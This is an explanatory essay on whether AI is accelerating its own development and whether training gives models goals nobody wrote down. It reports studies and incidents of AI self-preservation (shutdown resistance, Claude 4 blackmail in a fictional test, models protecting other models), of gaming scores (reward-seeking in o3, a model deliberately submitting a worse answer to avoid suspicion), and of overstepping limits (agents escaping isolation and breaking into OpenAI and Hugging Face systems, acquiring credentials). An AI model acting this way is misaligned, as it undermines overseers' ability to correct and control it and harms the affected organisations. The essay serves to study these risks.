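Developers already use AI heavily to build AI. Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote about 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, and that it merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as it had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit METR, calculated from this that Anthropic's researchers must be more than twice as productive, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He presented this as his own opinion and noted that colleagues disagreed.

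METR published a more direct assessment on 5 November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

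The pace may not have doubled, or may not stay doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own doubts. The true factor for well-specified tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index measures work that is easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also relies on models that the public can't use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

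Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Salvaggio points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. METR also criticised its host, saying that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

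Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount. If AI did half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the company would work only about 1.85 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast AI would only double the company's pace until it could help with the other half.

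Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the pace of improvement keeps rising without more staff or computing power, so a company that improves its models twice as fast hasn't necessarily reached it. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed the published experiments and found that some systems improve the way they make later improvements, but only in limited settings, and found no proof of reliably accelerating self-improvement. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

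The evidence is much clearer that people still direct the machines' work. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mostly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement on METR's view by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace of AI development could by default accelerate further. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

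The motivational defeaters, meaning motives that could prevent an intelligence explosion, are therefore still human. On 12 September, while METR was working inside the company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. METR's assessment ended less than seven weeks later, too soon to tell whether the call had made any difference.

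## What trained AI systems show about goals without a written utility function

The views also differ on whether reward can give a machine goals that nobody wrote down. Turing and Good both expected people to train their machines by reward and punishment, so anyone who thinks a takeover requires a machine with a lasting aim must explain how such training could produce one. That explanation isn't needed by those who think people could lose control just by handing over their work. Language models now provide some evidence about whether training can produce such goals, although none meets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

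### How reward and goal come apart

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Turing's two keys would have left a record of pleasure and pain for the machine to consult, but a language model needn't have such a record, because the score changes the model from outside. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward internally.

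In one example, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward. The program learned to run right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it.

Nobody had written "run to the right" as an objective or meant to reward it. The program had a trained tendency to run right, and it also had as-if purpose, since its behaviour steered towards the end of the level. Reward can therefore produce a goal that nobody wrote down, at least in these weaker senses of the word. But the program couldn't foresee that somebody might switch it off, so the example doesn't show that training produces aims a machine would defend.

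### Preferences that nobody chose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences are orderly enough for a utility function to represent them. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they preferred, A or B. Because the answers varied, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility and a spread around it, choosing the numbers that best fitted the answers. For example, if two averages differ by 1 and each outcome has a spread of 1, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 76 per cent of the time.

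The larger the model, the better the numbers predicted its choices. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences like those of the professor with her three contracts. Coin-toss answers to three such questions would form a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' answers did so less than 1 per cent of the time. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

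The models had some preferences that no developer is likely to have wanted. The numbers for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but they also gave lower utility to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

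This is good evidence that training can produce a utility function in the descriptive sense, as Anna had one without ever having seen the number 0.6. It supports the view that a trained machine may have preferences nobody chose. It is weaker evidence that those preferences are fully consistent, because the models had to answer A or B. A model that splits its answers evenly may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap. One could tell which by improving one option slightly, as Thornley did by adding a dollar to the egg, and seeing whether the split changes.

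The researchers also showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answered A would have looked indifferent. Such habits are common. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models were coherent about economic content but often gave different weights to identical investments when their labels or positions changed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that choices can also vary with the persona a model adopts and how researchers ask the question.

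In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that some of the inconsistency has a pattern. They asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might kill. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

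Their explanation is that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose that it uses each of these a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

A model that switches among several consistent rankings can choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Its combined choices then form a cycle, as votes in an election can. Mixtures of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single noisy ranking did, though one ranking was enough for some models on some subjects. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, and say nothing about the mechanism.

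Their results conflict with those of *Utility Engineering* less than they seem to, because they used a stricter test. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, the test requires it to choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. A model that chose A over C only 60 per cent of the time would fail, even though its preferences were not circular. The test also assumes that every option has the same kind of noise, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the spread differ between outcomes. The models failed the test even on city populations, which have right answers, so some of the inconsistency may come from gaps in their knowledge rather than competing values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that no single utility function fitted models' estimates of what a person would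 pay for things, but those estimates are guesses about somebody else's preferences.

The preferences a model states consistently in a questionnaire may have little influence on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the earlier result with seven newer models, and their fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

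Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard beat entries written without one 76.8 per cent of the time. When success would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. The researchers chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this lower win rate looks like the result of a trained tendency.

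A person who cared about saving lives in one country would presumably write a better essay if doing so would save those lives. The models' preferences didn't work this way, so a machine can have a utility function in the descriptive sense without having an aim that shapes its work. This one experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the models may not have believed in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations and the requests they refused. If models' preferences keep getting more consistent as the models get larger, a machine far more capable than people would be easier to describe with a utility function, but we would still need to find out which of its preferences it acted on.

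### Whether models resist being switched off

Shutdown experiments test directly whether a model will resist being shut down. In the best-known one, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

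The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, it resisted 67 per cent of the time. When they said this instruction took priority over every other, it resisted 2 per cent of the time.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models' instructions were simply unclear about which one mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The team counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

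| Version of the experiment | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice arrives during the task, with no earlier warning | 7% |
| Earlier instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini didn't sabotage the shutdown in all the runs outside the 7 per cent. It often tried to hand in its answers early or save them, as a conscientious employee might. In the second version, it sometimes went further and tried to disable or rename the shutdown script. Its written reasoning in those runs was about finishing the task or not losing its progress, and often raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. With the clearest versions of the instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini,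 also complied fully.

The last two rows of the table count heavily against a general drive to survive. A model that valued its own existence would have had more reason to resist when it was about to be replaced, and as much reason to resist after the task as during it. But the first two rows fit Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot fairly well. The model had an aim, could tell that a shutdown would prevent it from achieving that aim, and looked for a way to avoid the shutdown. Once the task was over, it had no aim left to protect, like a robot that wants to play well only while it is playing.

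Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind and its critics therefore disagree mostly about what to call the behaviour. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that models may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with a task, but give more weight to explicit instructions. Another replied that this is a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, tied to one task, and that the experiment gives no evidence that training has produced a general habit of self-preservation. On either account, the user stated the aim and the model worked out that a shutdown threatened it, without anyone having to write down a utility function or make self-preservation an objective.

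Clear instructions may not always be enough. If a model complies in all 1,000 runs, the true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 cases in a million runs. DeepMind's researchers accept that resistance could reappear in a modified version of the test. But they think the experiment mainly shows a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and gives little evidence that models pursue their own agenda.

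Thorstad gives further reasons for caution in interpreting the Palisade experiment. It involved only one kind of task, resisting shutdown did no serious harm, and the stubborn resistance came mainly from one of the 13 models. A model that finishes some mathematics against orders might still stop if continuing would cause a disaster. This is a fair objection to treating the results as a forecast, though an experiment that addressed it would be hard to run.

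Other results are harder to explain by the goal of finishing a task. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human loyalty from their training data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If either is right, a machine could resist human control without valuing its own survival, because of a tendency learned from human writing rather than from reward. These explanations are tentative, and they don't show what a far more capable machine would protect or how far it would go.

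### Models that aim at the score

Unlike the coin-collecting program, a language model can have information about the graders that score it, and it might come to aim at their approval instead of at what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intended.

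The researchers train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to change what each copy believes about the grader. One set says that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then gets a programming task that it can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the copy that believes the grader rewards finishing breaks the promise more often than the other copy, the grader's preference influences the model more than the leaders' does. If it breaks the promise less often, the leaders' preference has more influence.

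The researchers applied this to saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The figures are the percentages of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Saved version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, so it may already have assumed that finishing was rewarded. The difference between the copies grew nearly fivefold during the run, which suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more attentive to graders. In a separate test, training another model to cheat for reward raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

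This is the strongest evidence so far that reward can produce a goal its designers didn't intend. It is evidence of more than as-if purpose, because when the researchers changed a belief, the behaviour changed too, as one would expect if the model were using the belief to decide what to do. But the tests don't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The results also come from versions of o3 that OpenAI never meant to release, and the tendency varied from task to task.

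Models sometimes aim at a score in ordinary tests too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A much larger case followed in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI models in internal security tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the written reasoning of the agents, which were separate copies of the models working on the tests.

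METR used an AI system to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven cited wanting information about the program that scored the test, or access to it, and for about 60 this was the main reason. Many of the agents had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible to complete honestly. They also believed that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents put a great deal of work into meeting a requirement they wrongly believed existed.

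The agents also weren't only maximising their own scores. Twenty-one of the 100 mentioned helping their peers or the group, and some agents outside this sample ran experiments for the others that were likely to ruin their own chances. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent used the language of decision theory, but this is no more evidence of a stored utility function than Good's mention of the principle of rationality was. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

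These agents had a stated aim, to complete the test, and probably a trained tendency to care about the score. Together, these led them to act against people's wishes. As Omohundro and Bostrom would expect, 66 of the 100 also showed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared computing resources, and an aim as modest as passing a test was enough to produce it. The incident substantially supports the view that goals matter and the claim that they needn't take the form of a utility function. It gives less support to the view that intelligence is enough, since the attack had so much to do with what the agents were trying to achieve.

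The evidence about motives is incomplete. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what caused its behaviour. METR also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the link to reward is plausible but unproven.

A month before the incident, METR (2026) had reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to complete the task or appear to complete it. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Much of what the agents did in July fits that pattern, because they were trying to get a passing score on a test that would soon be over. That aim gives a machine little reason to seek lasting control over people. A far more capable machine might have a reason if its score could still change after the test,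 or if it cared about all its future scores, because it would then benefit from controlling whoever awards them.
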